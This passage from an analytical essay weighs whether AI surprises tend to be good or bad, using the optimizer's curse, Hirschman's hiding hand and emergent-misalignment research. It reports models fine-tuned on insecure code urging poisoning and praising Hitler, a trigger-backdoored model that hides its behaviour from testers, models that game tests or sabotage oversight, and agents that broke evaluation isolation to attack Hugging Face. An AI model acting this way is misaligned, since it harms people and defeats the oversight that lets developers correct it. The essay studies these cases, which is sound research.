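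A plan can also disappoint because of how someone chose it. Suppose three options are equally good, and a fair test scores each one too high or too low by a random amount. The option with the highest score probably has the luckiest error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If the errors are independent and follow the normal curve, the best of three scores is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options the figure is 1.54, and with 30 it is about 2.

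Choosing the option with the highest score can still be the right decision, but *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that it is a mistake to expect the option to be as good as its score. This predictable disappointment can at first seem to contradict the law of total expectation, the theorem behind "no net surprise".

The two are compatible. The test is fair in the sense that repeated scores for one option would average out to its true value. But a forecaster who has just seen a high score needs to know the average true value of options that score this high. That average is lower than the score, because high scores tend to include lucky errors. A consistent forecaster has already allowed for this and expects no disappointment.

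Imagine a developer choosing between ten versions of an AI model by their score on a safety test. The versions' true scores vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 3, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 4. The scores that the developer sees have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the best of the ten will average about 70 + (1.54 × 5) = 77.7. To correct it by Bayes' rule, the developer moves the score back towards the average:

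corrected score = average + (true variance / (true variance + error variance)) × (score − average)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the fraction is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36 and the corrected score is about 72.8. The chosen version is nearly three points better than average, but a developer who expected 77.7 will get about five points less.

The correction is accurate only if the developer has a good estimate of how much the versions really differ. If the true standard deviation were 1 instead of 3, a score of 77.7 would shrink to about 70.5. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly objects that it often isn't obvious what to assume before seeing the scores.

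When some tests are noisier than others, the correction can change which option to choose as well as how well it is expected to do. Another commenter there imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine are rough, and the highest reads 60. The commenter generated the labels at random, and all nine of those boxes held 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 was the best choice. A similar problem arises when choosing between a safety method with a long record and several new ones with promising early results.

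The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The average disappointment is 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation of test error apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. Their original paper reported 0.22 and 0.05, which were too low because of a simulation error.

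The curse can also affect pessimists. Someone who collects ten noisy estimates of the risk from AI and believes the most alarming one will tend to get good surprises, for the same reason. The direction of the surprises depends on whether people choose what looks best or what looks worst.

A simple remedy for random errors is to test the chosen version again on new questions. Luck in the second test can't have influenced a choice the developer had already made, so the new score is a fair estimate. Carlsmith similarly says developers should keep some of their attempts to provoke bad behaviour out of training and use them only as a check.

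A second test won't help if it has the same fault as the first. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them will do well on the new questions too. Its high score isn't due to luck, so a correction for random error would be too small, and choosing the highest score could favour the models that are best at recognising tests.

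## The case that surprises will often be good

People who expect good surprises from AI mostly argue from how humans respond to surprises. They say that people fix bad surprises and keep good ones, and that forecasters underestimate human ingenuity. A random change to a working design usually harms it, for example, but engineers can undo the change. Most reasons for expecting bad surprises leave out this response. Those who expect good surprises also point out that technology, including machine learning, has often worked better than sceptics expected.

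### Hirschman's hiding hand

In *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman describes a paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in East Pakistan (now Bangladesh). It opened in 1953 to make pulp from the bamboo forests upstream. By the mill's seventh year, the bamboo had flowered, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The dead stalks fell apart on their way down the river, and new ones would take years to grow. The mill had lost the source of about 85% of its raw material. Its managers imported pulp for a while, then set up a network to collect bamboo from villages across East Pakistan, cut other timber and began research on faster-growing plants.

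Hirschman thought this was more than luck. Creativity always comes as a surprise, he argued, so planners can't count on it, and they avoid any task that obviously requires it. They take on such a task only if they underestimate how hard it is. He called whatever conceals the difficulty from them the hiding hand. Planners then get a bad surprise when the trouble appears and a good one when they find they can deal with it.

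This works only if the trouble comes late enough. People who have already put money and reputation into a project will fight to save it, but they may drop one that has barely started. Hirschman contrasts two colonial schemes in East Africa. Administrators abandoned a groundnut-growing scheme after a few years. The Owen Falls power station in Uganda also struggled, because the industry it was meant to supply never arrived, but its managers built power lines to Kenya and to smaller Ugandan towns, and it survived. Hirschman admits that survival doesn't prove it was a good investment. He also warns that people have to be rather lucky for the hiding hand to lead them into problems they can solve.

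If he is right, people who list the dangers of AI will tend to miss the remedies, because nobody has invented them yet. This is close to Cowen's point that destruction is easier to picture than creation, but it adds a testable claim.

### The test on 2,062 projects

Hirschman had studied only 11 projects. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) used data on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013, including dams, railways, roads and power stations. They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, benefits should typically exceed their forecasts by more than costs did. Costs averaged 139% of forecast and benefits 90%. Railways cost 40% more than planned and carried 34% fewer passengers. None of the eight project types delivered more benefits than forecast on average.

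For 327 of the projects, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had figures for both costs and benefits. In 22% of these, benefits came in higher relative to forecast than costs did. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, cost 45% more than planned but brought 90% more benefits. The other 78% fit what they call the malevolent hiding hand, which hides both the difficulties and people's inability to overcome them. Planners didn't seem to learn, since cost overruns showed no significant trend over the decades and benefit shortfalls grew slightly.

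The 78% is broad enough to include a project whose costs and benefits both matched their forecasts exactly. A project can also turn out worse than expected and still be good. If planners expect benefits worth twice the costs, and both forecasts are wrong by the average amount, the benefits are still worth 2 × 0.90/1.39, or about 1.3 times the costs.

The published replies respond to an earlier version of the test, which Flyvbjerg reported in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, calls the test a straw man. He finds it ironic to use cost–benefit analysis to refute an idea that Hirschman had directed against such analysis, and he objects that Flyvbjerg ignores unplanned effects and benefits over a project's full life. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein measure benefits mainly by use in the first year, though they say that projects with a poor first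 year tend to keep falling short. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, accepts that Hirschman had too little evidence but wants to count a project's wider effects on development.

Ika also analyzed 161 World Bank projects and found the good pattern more often than the bad one. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, objects that these results came from asking supervisors to remember a project and rate it from 1 to 7, with 4 or more counting as success. If the answers were random, 57% of projects would count as successful, and supervisors have reasons to remember their own projects favorably. He also cites a review that found that wider effects, where they exist, typically add 10–20% to benefits. Adding 20% would raise average benefits from 90% to 108% of forecast, while average costs were 139% of forecast. Even the Karnaphuli mill later failed. But Flyvbjerg agrees that the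 hiding hand exists in about one project in five.

A later test had the opposite result. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, studied 43 dams and estimated their benefits over 40 years of operation. Costs averaged 152% of forecast and benefits 189%, although the difference was only weakly significant.

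| Test | Projects | Good pattern | Bad pattern | What counts as the good pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Sunstein | 327 of eight types | 22% | 78% | Benefits beat their forecast by more than costs did |
| Ika | 161 World Bank projects | 13% | 3% | Supervisors remember poor management but a good result |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins | 43 World Bank dams | 33% | 21% | Dam went over budget but was still worth its cost |

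The rows aren't directly comparable. In the last two, most of the remaining projects never had the kind of trouble that would put them in either column. Only 18% of the 78 dams in Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's own data fit the good pattern, so much of the disagreement is about what to count. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins include dams that were worth building even if they fell short of their forecasts. They also value the electricity at what it would have cost to generate from fossil fuels, so a dam could do well because fuel became expensive, even if its managers showed no ingenuity. They warn that the World Bank probably appraises projects more carefully than most lenders.

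Thiel and Grabher (2023), in *Abolish, accept, apply*, discuss a proposal that treats both patterns as real. Ika likewise thinks it is more useful to ask when the hiding hand works than whether the principle is right. For the hiding hand to work with AI, trouble would have to appear while people can still do something about it.

These studies also measure surprises against the forecasts of people who wanted to build. A critic who had expected the average project to cost twice its budget would have been pleasantly surprised. The large sample is therefore good evidence that AI developers' plans will turn out too hopeful, but little evidence about whether a pessimist's forecast will turn out too gloomy.

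### Repairing the bad surprises and keeping the good ones

Most surprises can be bad and the overall effect still good if people repair the damage fast enough. Suppose each year brings ten new surprises from AI, seven bad and three good, and each does one unit of harm or good for every year it lasts. If people fix the bad ones after a year and keep the good ones for ten, each year's surprises eventually do 7 units of harm and 30 units of good. With *b* bad surprises and *g* good ones of equal size, the total is positive if

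*g* × *T*good > *b* × *T*bad

where *T* is how long each kind lasts. In this example, people have a little over four years to fix the bad ones before the total turns negative.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives reasons to expect this kind of correction. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world mostly through slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factories first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. The essay predicts that AI's large effects will also take decades, which would give people time to find faults.

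In a thought experiment, someone tells an AI system to make paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. The essay argues that such a system would never gain that much control. A system that literal might steal paperclips or ignore traffic laws when asked to fetch some from a shop as quickly as possible, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.

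The essay also recommends resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. For example, a model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but email filters, secure browsers and staff training can still stop the fraud. According to the essay, defences like these should also help against misaligned AI systems.

People have to notice faults before they can correct them. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the inputs used to train it was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected sepsis. Hospitals could discover this fault because they found out which patients had sepsis. The effects of social media's recommendation algorithms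 on people are much harder to show, and the essay cites them as an example of harm that markets and regulators failed to correct.

The kind of schemer Carlsmith describes would be even harder to catch, because it would pass the early tests that the paperclip system fails. The essay presents such deception as an engineering problem and predicts that AI will help detect it.

People also have to survive the fault with enough control to repair it. The essay accepts that the failure of a sufficiently powerful company could bring down civilisation, and argues for preventing such concentrations of power. Its analysis excludes military AI.

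Finally, repairs have to keep up with new faults. If, in the earlier example, people can fix only five of the seven bad surprises each year, the backlog grows by two a year. Since each good surprise lasts ten years, no more than 30 are in effect at once, so after 15 years the unrepaired faults outnumber them. The essay acknowledges that very rapid adoption could leave regulators too little time to act, though it reports that no examples of this had been seen in high-stakes work when it was published.

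Some optimists extend the argument to systems more capable than people. People would align a system about as capable as themselves, which would help them align a slightly stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. Each step would be small, so much of what people learned at one step should still apply at the next. But small risks add up over many steps. If each of 20 generations has a 98% chance of being aligned, provided that the one before it was, the chance that all 20 are aligned is about 67%. If tests catch nine in ten failures, and developers try again after each one they catch, the chance rises to about 96%. However, the tests might be worthless after the first failure they miss, because a misaligned system would then be helping to test its successors.

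### Machine learning that worked too well for the sceptics

Pope's reply to the Bankless interview gives examples of machine-learning methods that worked when experts expected them to fail. One is generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Yudkowsky had argued that complicated ideas rarely work on the first try, and assumed that these networks hadn't. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked in less than a day.

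Pope's larger example is deep learning. Standard theory predicted that a network with far more adjustable numbers than it seemed to need would memorise its training data and fail on anything new. Such networks turned out to work well on new data. With almost no changes, the transformer, a design developed for language, could also learn to recognise images, process audio and play games.

Pope concludes from cases like these that someone who overestimates the difficulty of machine learning probably overestimates the difficulty of alignment too. He also rejects the comparison with computer security, because attackers look for the 1% of attacks that a defence misses, while the training process doesn't search for gaps in the developers' methods. He therefore thinks a technique that gave AI systems good values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution.

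Flyvbjerg and Sunstein object that Hirschman's collection of successes can't show how common success is, and the same objection applies to Pope's examples. Pope himself says that researchers have tried a great many approaches and that most don't work very well. If one idea in 50 works immediately, a field that tries 1,000 ideas will produce 20 such successes. The examples are better evidence about particular sceptics, who made firm predictions that failed.

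These surprises are also mostly about capability, so they can't settle whether alignment will be easy. Researchers can tell from the scores when a network has failed to learn, but they may not notice when it has learned to impress its testers.

Pope replies that advances in capability usually work well with existing alignment methods. He expects techniques such as training on people's ratings to carry over to new designs, with ordinary engineering problems along the way. If that pattern continues, existing alignment methods will usually still work after a capability surprise. But the record he cites comes from systems that people could supervise, so it is weaker evidence about systems that could deceive people.

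### The record of earlier inventions

Few people would give up fire, printing or electricity, and many optimists expect AI to join that list. But many technologies became acceptable only after people had fixed their problems. *AI as Normal Technology* lists American industries where companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. The companies didn't pay the full cost of accidents, so they kept neglecting safety until regulation made them pay. This history is better evidence that people can fix a technology's problems than that new technology is harmless from the start.

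The record is much less informative about extinction, because people can only count inventions they survived. If each of the hundred inventions in Alexander's count had an independent 3% chance of wiping out humanity, humanity would have had about a 5% chance of surviving them all. But any survivors would find no extinctions in the record, just as they would if the risk had been zero.

No one could have survived to record an invention that ended humanity, but people can record disasters that leave survivors. If inventions had often come close to ending humanity, history should contain many that killed a tenth or a quarter of the world's people, and it doesn't. This is some reason for optimism about AI, provided that AI fails in the same ways as earlier inventions. It may not, because AI might try to stop people from regulating it, which earlier inventions could not do.

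### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people could avoid an AI takeover without handling AI very well. He calls this "success without dignity", after Eliezer Yudkowsky's slogan "death with dignity". He puts the chance of avoiding takeover at more than 10% even if the AI safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries.

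He says that aligning systems of roughly human ability might be easy, though it might also be extremely hard. Fairly basic measures could be enough, such as training AI "watchdogs" to find dangers in other systems, or searching hard for situations in which a system misbehaves. If aligned systems then greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, they could do safety research and help enforce standards. He points out that someone can sleep under a bednet full of holes and still not catch malaria. He says most successful human efforts look messy up close, including the eradication of smallpox and the avoidance of any nuclear explosions since 1945 other than tests.

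These examples are also successes, so they show that muddling through is possible but not how often it works. Karnofsky also considers the main reasons his picture might be wrong. AI systems might become far more powerful than their supervisors too quickly, even systems with human-level ability might have dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might do damage that many aligned ones couldn't prevent. He thinks each is less than 50% likely. But if each independently had a 40% chance of being true, and any one would mean disaster, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.6³, or about 22%.

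That is well above the 10% he claims, but disaster is still much more likely than not. Karnofsky says he wants people to see that modest improvements are worth making, and that he doesn't want anyone to relax. In this example, halving one of the three risks raises the chance of success from 22% to 29%. The value of such improvements is less obvious to people who picture a long row of obstacles, each almost certain to be fatal.

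## What surprises from AI systems have looked like so far

If surprises from AI tend to be mostly good or mostly bad, the pattern may already be visible in how AI systems have behaved. This is hard to check because people who see a strange result often decide afterwards that they expected it, so a result is useful evidence only if someone recorded their expectation beforehand. There are few such cases, and most were good news for some people and bad news for others.

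### Insecure code and evil answers

In 2024, researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, were studying whether language models can describe habits they pick up in training. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it.

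The researchers then asked the model to rate the security of its code and its own alignment out of 100. It gave its code 15 and its alignment only 40, so they investigated. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm. But when they asked it harmless questions, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised someone who was tired of their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave answers like these 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Jan Betley and colleagues published the result in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

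*On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Owain Evans, who leads the group, on a survey they ran before publication. AI safety researchers read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results "highly surprising", especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. They rated surprise rather than probability, so their answers can't be used to check calibration. But they didn't know which results were real, so hindsight couldn't bias their ratings.

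After the result was published, many people online said it was obvious. One of them had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, but the result still surprised him.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. So the flaws alone weren't the cause, and it mattered that the answers seemed to work against the user. Another model was trained on examples that contained insecure code only when the user's request included a trigger. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that this model behaved normally until someone used the trigger, so a tester who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong.

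Training data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated right and wrong answers to thousands of questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on right answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

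The effect was weaker with more realistic data. When Wang and colleagues used human-written text, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but it deceived people more and did more to sabotage their oversight.

### The same result as good news

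Yudkowsky hadn't predicted emergent misalignment either, but he called it "possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far". If teaching a model to write bad code also makes it cruel, its good behaviours must be connected too, so developers might be able to improve many of them at once.

The researchers in the survey seem to have expected bad training to have narrower effects, so the experiment's result was a bad surprise for them. The same result was a good surprise for Yudkowsky, who had expected a model's good behaviours to be less connected.

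Yudkowsky didn't think the result changed the eventual outcome. He and Soares call it a positive update, "albeit a minor one", in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* on their book's website. They take it as evidence that fairly weak AI systems may be more useful than they had expected, but give two reasons why it matters little for superintelligence.

Whatever a model has learned as "goodness" probably only resembles the real thing. The learned version might give too much weight to social consensus, and a superintelligence that pushed the world hard in that direction could produce something terrible. A system can also have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. Light tuning makes today's models profess virtue or vice, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the important question is what determines which role a model plays.

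If good behaviours are connected, training a model on one of them should also improve others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, using a small open model they had trained to be helpful but not safe. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the harmful requests in their tests. They fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to a single kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. They wrote the safe answers from one of four ethical outlooks, such as judging actions by their consequences or following strict moral rules.

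All the narrowly trained copies became much safer in general, including on kinds of requests researchers had filtered out of their training. Even the worst copy gave about 56 percentage points fewer harmful answers than the original. The copies also picked up much of the intended moral outlook. For instance, those trained on answers based on consequences were more likely to agree with utilitarian statements than those trained on answers based on rules.

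This supports the optimistic reading, but Del Pinal and colleagues were looking for the effect, so it wasn't a surprise. A model that learns to refuse harassment and then also refuses to spread misinformation has generalized less far than one that learns to write bad code and then praises Hitler. They also tested only one small model.

The evidence on repairing a misaligned model is mixed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI completely suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a different model alternately on good and bad financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to repair it, and later bad training didn't undo the repair. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the quick repair largely disappeared, and they could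 misalign the repaired model again. They used only one model, so this doesn't refute the OpenAI result, but it shows that some of what looks like a change of values may be a change of style.

Preventing these surprises has been even harder. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose original training included different kinds of text about AI. Some gave fewer misaligned answers at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

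A possible explanation is that models learn many kinds of character from human writing, and that fine-tuning strengthens some and weakens others. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found internal features linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features the other way brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. If this explanation is right, the mechanism favors neither good nor bad surprises, and the direction depends on what people train models to do.

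*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* gives a less dramatic reading. It reports that the replicated model talked freely about subjects GPT-4o usually avoids, such as religion, and describes it as arguably better at doing what the prompt asked. Losing a filter doesn't obviously explain the antifreeze example, but it may explain some of the answers that testers count as misaligned.

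### Consistent errors and random ones

Emergently misaligned models are inconsistent, in that the same model may give a kind answer to a question and then a malicious one when asked again. Whether AI systems fail randomly or in the same way each time affects what kind of surprises to expect from them.

The older worry is that a capable system will pursue the wrong goal consistently. In 2023 the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued for the opposite, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He later tested this with others, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report the results. They split a model's errors into two parts:

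error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose an AI system should set a thermostat to 20 degrees. One version always sets it to 23, and another sets it to 17 or 23 with equal chance. The average squared error is 9 for both, but it is all bias in the first version and all variance in the second. Averaging the settings from nine independent runs reduces the second version's error to 1 but leaves the first version's at 9.

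Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They measured it by asking models each question at least 30 times, using science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. In every case, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

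Model size had a less regular effect. Larger models in one family made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

Random errors would be a good surprise for someone who expects an AI to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly, but a bad one for a company that needs reliable work on long tasks. They also make backups more useful, because copies of the system will tend to fail at different times.

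But random errors can still be predictably bad, even when it's hard to predict what will go wrong. Nobody can tell whether the second thermostat will make the room too hot or too cold, but either is worse than the intended 20 degrees. Similarly, in Fisher's model, random changes to a nearly perfect design usually do harm. A consistent bias stops being a surprise once people have seen it a few times, because it becomes easier to anticipate.

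Error-incoherence is also the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise even as the amount of random error falls. If total error falls from 100 to 20 while the random share rises from 50% to 80%, the random part falls from 50 to 16 and the consistent part falls from 50 to 4. The method also needs a known right answer to measure errors against, and a system that answered every test correctly in order to gain power later would have no errors to measure.

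### A null result and an attack

By 2025, language models were outscoring experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning. Researchers and policy experts worried that the models would help beginners acquire dangerous skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models from three companies, without some of the usual safety filters.

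Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Anyone going by the test scores would have expected the AI group to do clearly better. The participants without AI made a similar mistake. During the trial they became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it had helped less. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

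This result was a good surprise for people worried about misuse, but disappointing for anyone hoping that AI would soon train laboratory technicians. It is weak evidence, because only nine people finished. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are more capable.

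A more recent surprise was bad. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cyber-security evaluation worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described the attack the next month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Why a tally misleads

Counting the bad cases in a list like this doesn't reliably show how often surprises are bad, because testers mostly look for failures. In the original experiment on insecure code, misaligned answers were more than three times as common on the selected questions as on the larger set. Choosing revealing questions helps testers find a problem, but it doesn't give them a good estimate of how common the problem is.

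Bad news also makes more striking headlines. Quanta's headline was about an AI that turned into something evil, and The Decoder's was about one that admired Hitler. A headline about a model's good behaviours being connected would have been just as accurate.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If people are *r* times as likely to record a bad surprise as a good one, then

odds of bad to good on record = *r* × true odds of bad to good

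If good and bad surprises are equally common but people are four times as likely to record the bad ones, 80% of the surprises on record will be bad. Nobody has measured how much more likely people are to record bad surprises, so we can't tell from an 80% share whether bad surprises are more common or just recorded more often.

Some omissions make AI look worse than it is, but others make it look better, because some bad surprises went unnoticed. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations* reports internal signs of misalignment in models with as little as 5% bad training data, while the best behavioural tests detected a problem only at 50% or more. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident and could easily have missed it.

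The count also depends on what we treat as one surprise, which is the problem of multiple partitions in real cases. Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training models on numbers such as 666, and other researchers later did so with bad advice about medicine and extreme sports. Once the first result was known, the later ones were much less surprising, so together they are closer to one discovery than to several. Someone could still record each as a separate bad surprise.

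People also tend to forget that good outcomes were surprising once they get used to them. Joe Carlsmith pointed out in a December 2025 talk that it hasn't been very hard to make AI systems into fairly reasonable assistants. People who use these assistants every day rarely find this surprising, just as few people now remember which machine-learning methods sceptics expected to fail.

### Failures, successes and weak systems

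In the talk, Carlsmith also returned to his complaint that some people count failures of alignment but not successes. His example was "Sydney", the strange personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Many people became more worried when they saw it. He argued that if they were right to become more worried, they should have become less worried as later chatbots mostly didn't behave that way.

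The usual reply is that good behaviour in weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones will behave. Some safety researchers say they always expected that training on people's ratings would seem to work for years. They expect it to fail once systems can tell when people are checking, or can do work that people can't judge. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that a weak system will play whatever role its developers give it.

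Bayes' rule can show when this reply works. Suppose someone has 90% credence in an AI catastrophe, and a new model will behave either well or badly in a test. How much the result should change their credence depends on how likely they thought good behaviour was if the catastrophe is coming, and how likely they thought it was if it isn't.

| Chance of good behaviour if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | Credence after good behaviour | Credence after bad behaviour |
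|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 89.1% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 99% | 82.0% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

The first row shows that the people Carlsmith criticises are partly justified. A pessimist who expected today's systems to behave well can update a lot after a failure and very little after a success without being inconsistent. But small updates add up. If 20 independent models in a row behave well, the pessimist's credence should fall from 90% to about 57%. Real models share methods and training data, so they aren't independent and the fall should be smaller, though not zero.

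The last row is the strongest version of the reply, in which weak systems behave the same whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Their behavior would then be no evidence either way, so someone who believes this can ignore every success but can't treat failures such as Sydney as a warning.

Some kinds of failure may be more informative about superintelligence than others, but the same should be true of successes, so this alone is not a clear reason to treat the two differently. A system caught hiding its aims from testers would be more relevant than one that was rude. An informative success would be a capable system behaving well when it had a real opportunity to escape and no reason to think anyone was watching.

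How much today's successes should reassure people depends on what they expected beforehand, and few of them wrote that down. A pessimist who says in 2026 that they always expected good behaviour at this level of ability may be right, and so may an optimist who says that pessimists used to expect much worse.

### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, people would make their predictions before anyone ran the experiments. The organisers would first choose the experiments, including some that might bring good news, such as a test of whether narrow safety training generalises to other behaviour. Forecasters with a range of views would then give a probability for each possible result and say how good or bad it would be. Someone else would run the experiments and publish every result.

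Two studies have already done parts of this. Betley and colleagues asked people to judge results without knowing which were real, but only after the experiments were over, and they didn't ask for probabilities. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance and fixed their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't choose a more exciting outcome afterwards. Combining these methods would give a record of surprises little influenced by hindsight or the search for headlines.

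*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that some safety tests measure a model only once, so researchers can confuse behaviour the model already had with the effects of fine-tuning, or a loss of ability with a change in alignment. The organisers would therefore have to test each model before and after training, and check for accidental differences like the answer lengths that misled Rao and colleagues at first.

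The organisers could then compare every result with the average value each forecaster had expected. This would answer each of the four questions about direction separately. If optimists were usually disappointed while pessimists were about right, that would support the pessimists' picture of AI, and the reverse would support the optimists' picture.

Showing that surprises from AI tend to be good or bad would take many experiments. If good and bad surprises are equally likely, at least six out of ten will be bad about 38% of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 will be bad only about 3% of the time. Related experiments provide less evidence than independent ones, so ten versions of the insecure-code study wouldn't be nearly enough.

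The organisers could repeat the test with each new generation of models and ask forecasters to state in advance the level of capability at which they expect good behaviour to break down. Pessimists would have to become less worried if models passed the level they named and still behaved well, and optimists would have to become more worried if the behaviour broke down as predicted. But the results would be weak evidence about a forecast that trouble starts only with superintelligence, since no superintelligent system would be available to test.

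## How forecasters allow for what they have not thought of

Even a fair test covers only the results that someone thought to list. Forecasters allow for the rest by estimating how likely something new is, or how far to trust an argument. Neither estimate shows whether the new thing will be good or bad, so forecasters have to judge that themselves, and they often do so without noticing.

### The "something else" category

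The simplest method is to reserve some probability for outcomes the forecaster hasn't listed. This catch-all category might get 10% or 30%, depending on how complete the forecaster thinks the list is.

People tend to leave too little probability for causes they have not thought of. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave car mechanics and others a list of reasons a car might fail to start. When the list named only the battery, the fuel system and the engine, people attributed about 22% of failures to all other causes. When the list split those other causes into named items, such as the ignition system and mischief, people attributed about 44% to them. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but they gave ignition problems less weight when the list didn't mention them.

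This neglect can make a forecast too pessimistic or too optimistic. If a list of AI's effects names six dangers and lumps the benefits under "other", people will probably give the benefits too little weight. Naming the benefits and lumping the dangers together will have the opposite effect.

Even a catch-all of the right size needs a value before anyone can use it. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to good outcomes worth +10, 20% to bad outcomes worth −10, and 30% to something else, worth *v* on average. The expected value is

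(0.5 × 10) + (0.2 × −10) + 0.3*v* = 3 + 0.3*v*

The total is negative only if *v* is below −10, so the unlisted outcomes would have to be worse on average than the bad ones on the list. Many people drop the catch-all and scale up the other probabilities to add up to 100%. That gives an expected value of 3/0.7, or about 4.3, the same as the formula gives when *v* is 4.3. They are therefore in effect assuming that the unlisted outcomes are as good, on average, as the listed ones.

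### How likely is something new?

Nobody can give a probability to a particular invention they haven't thought of, but they can give one to the next invention being unlike any before it. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules for doing this. One of them is

chance that the next case is new = (α*k* + θ) / (*n* + θ)

where *n* is the number of cases so far and *k* is the number of different kinds among them. The number θ reflects how much novelty the forecaster expected at the start, and α reflects how much each new kind makes them expect more.

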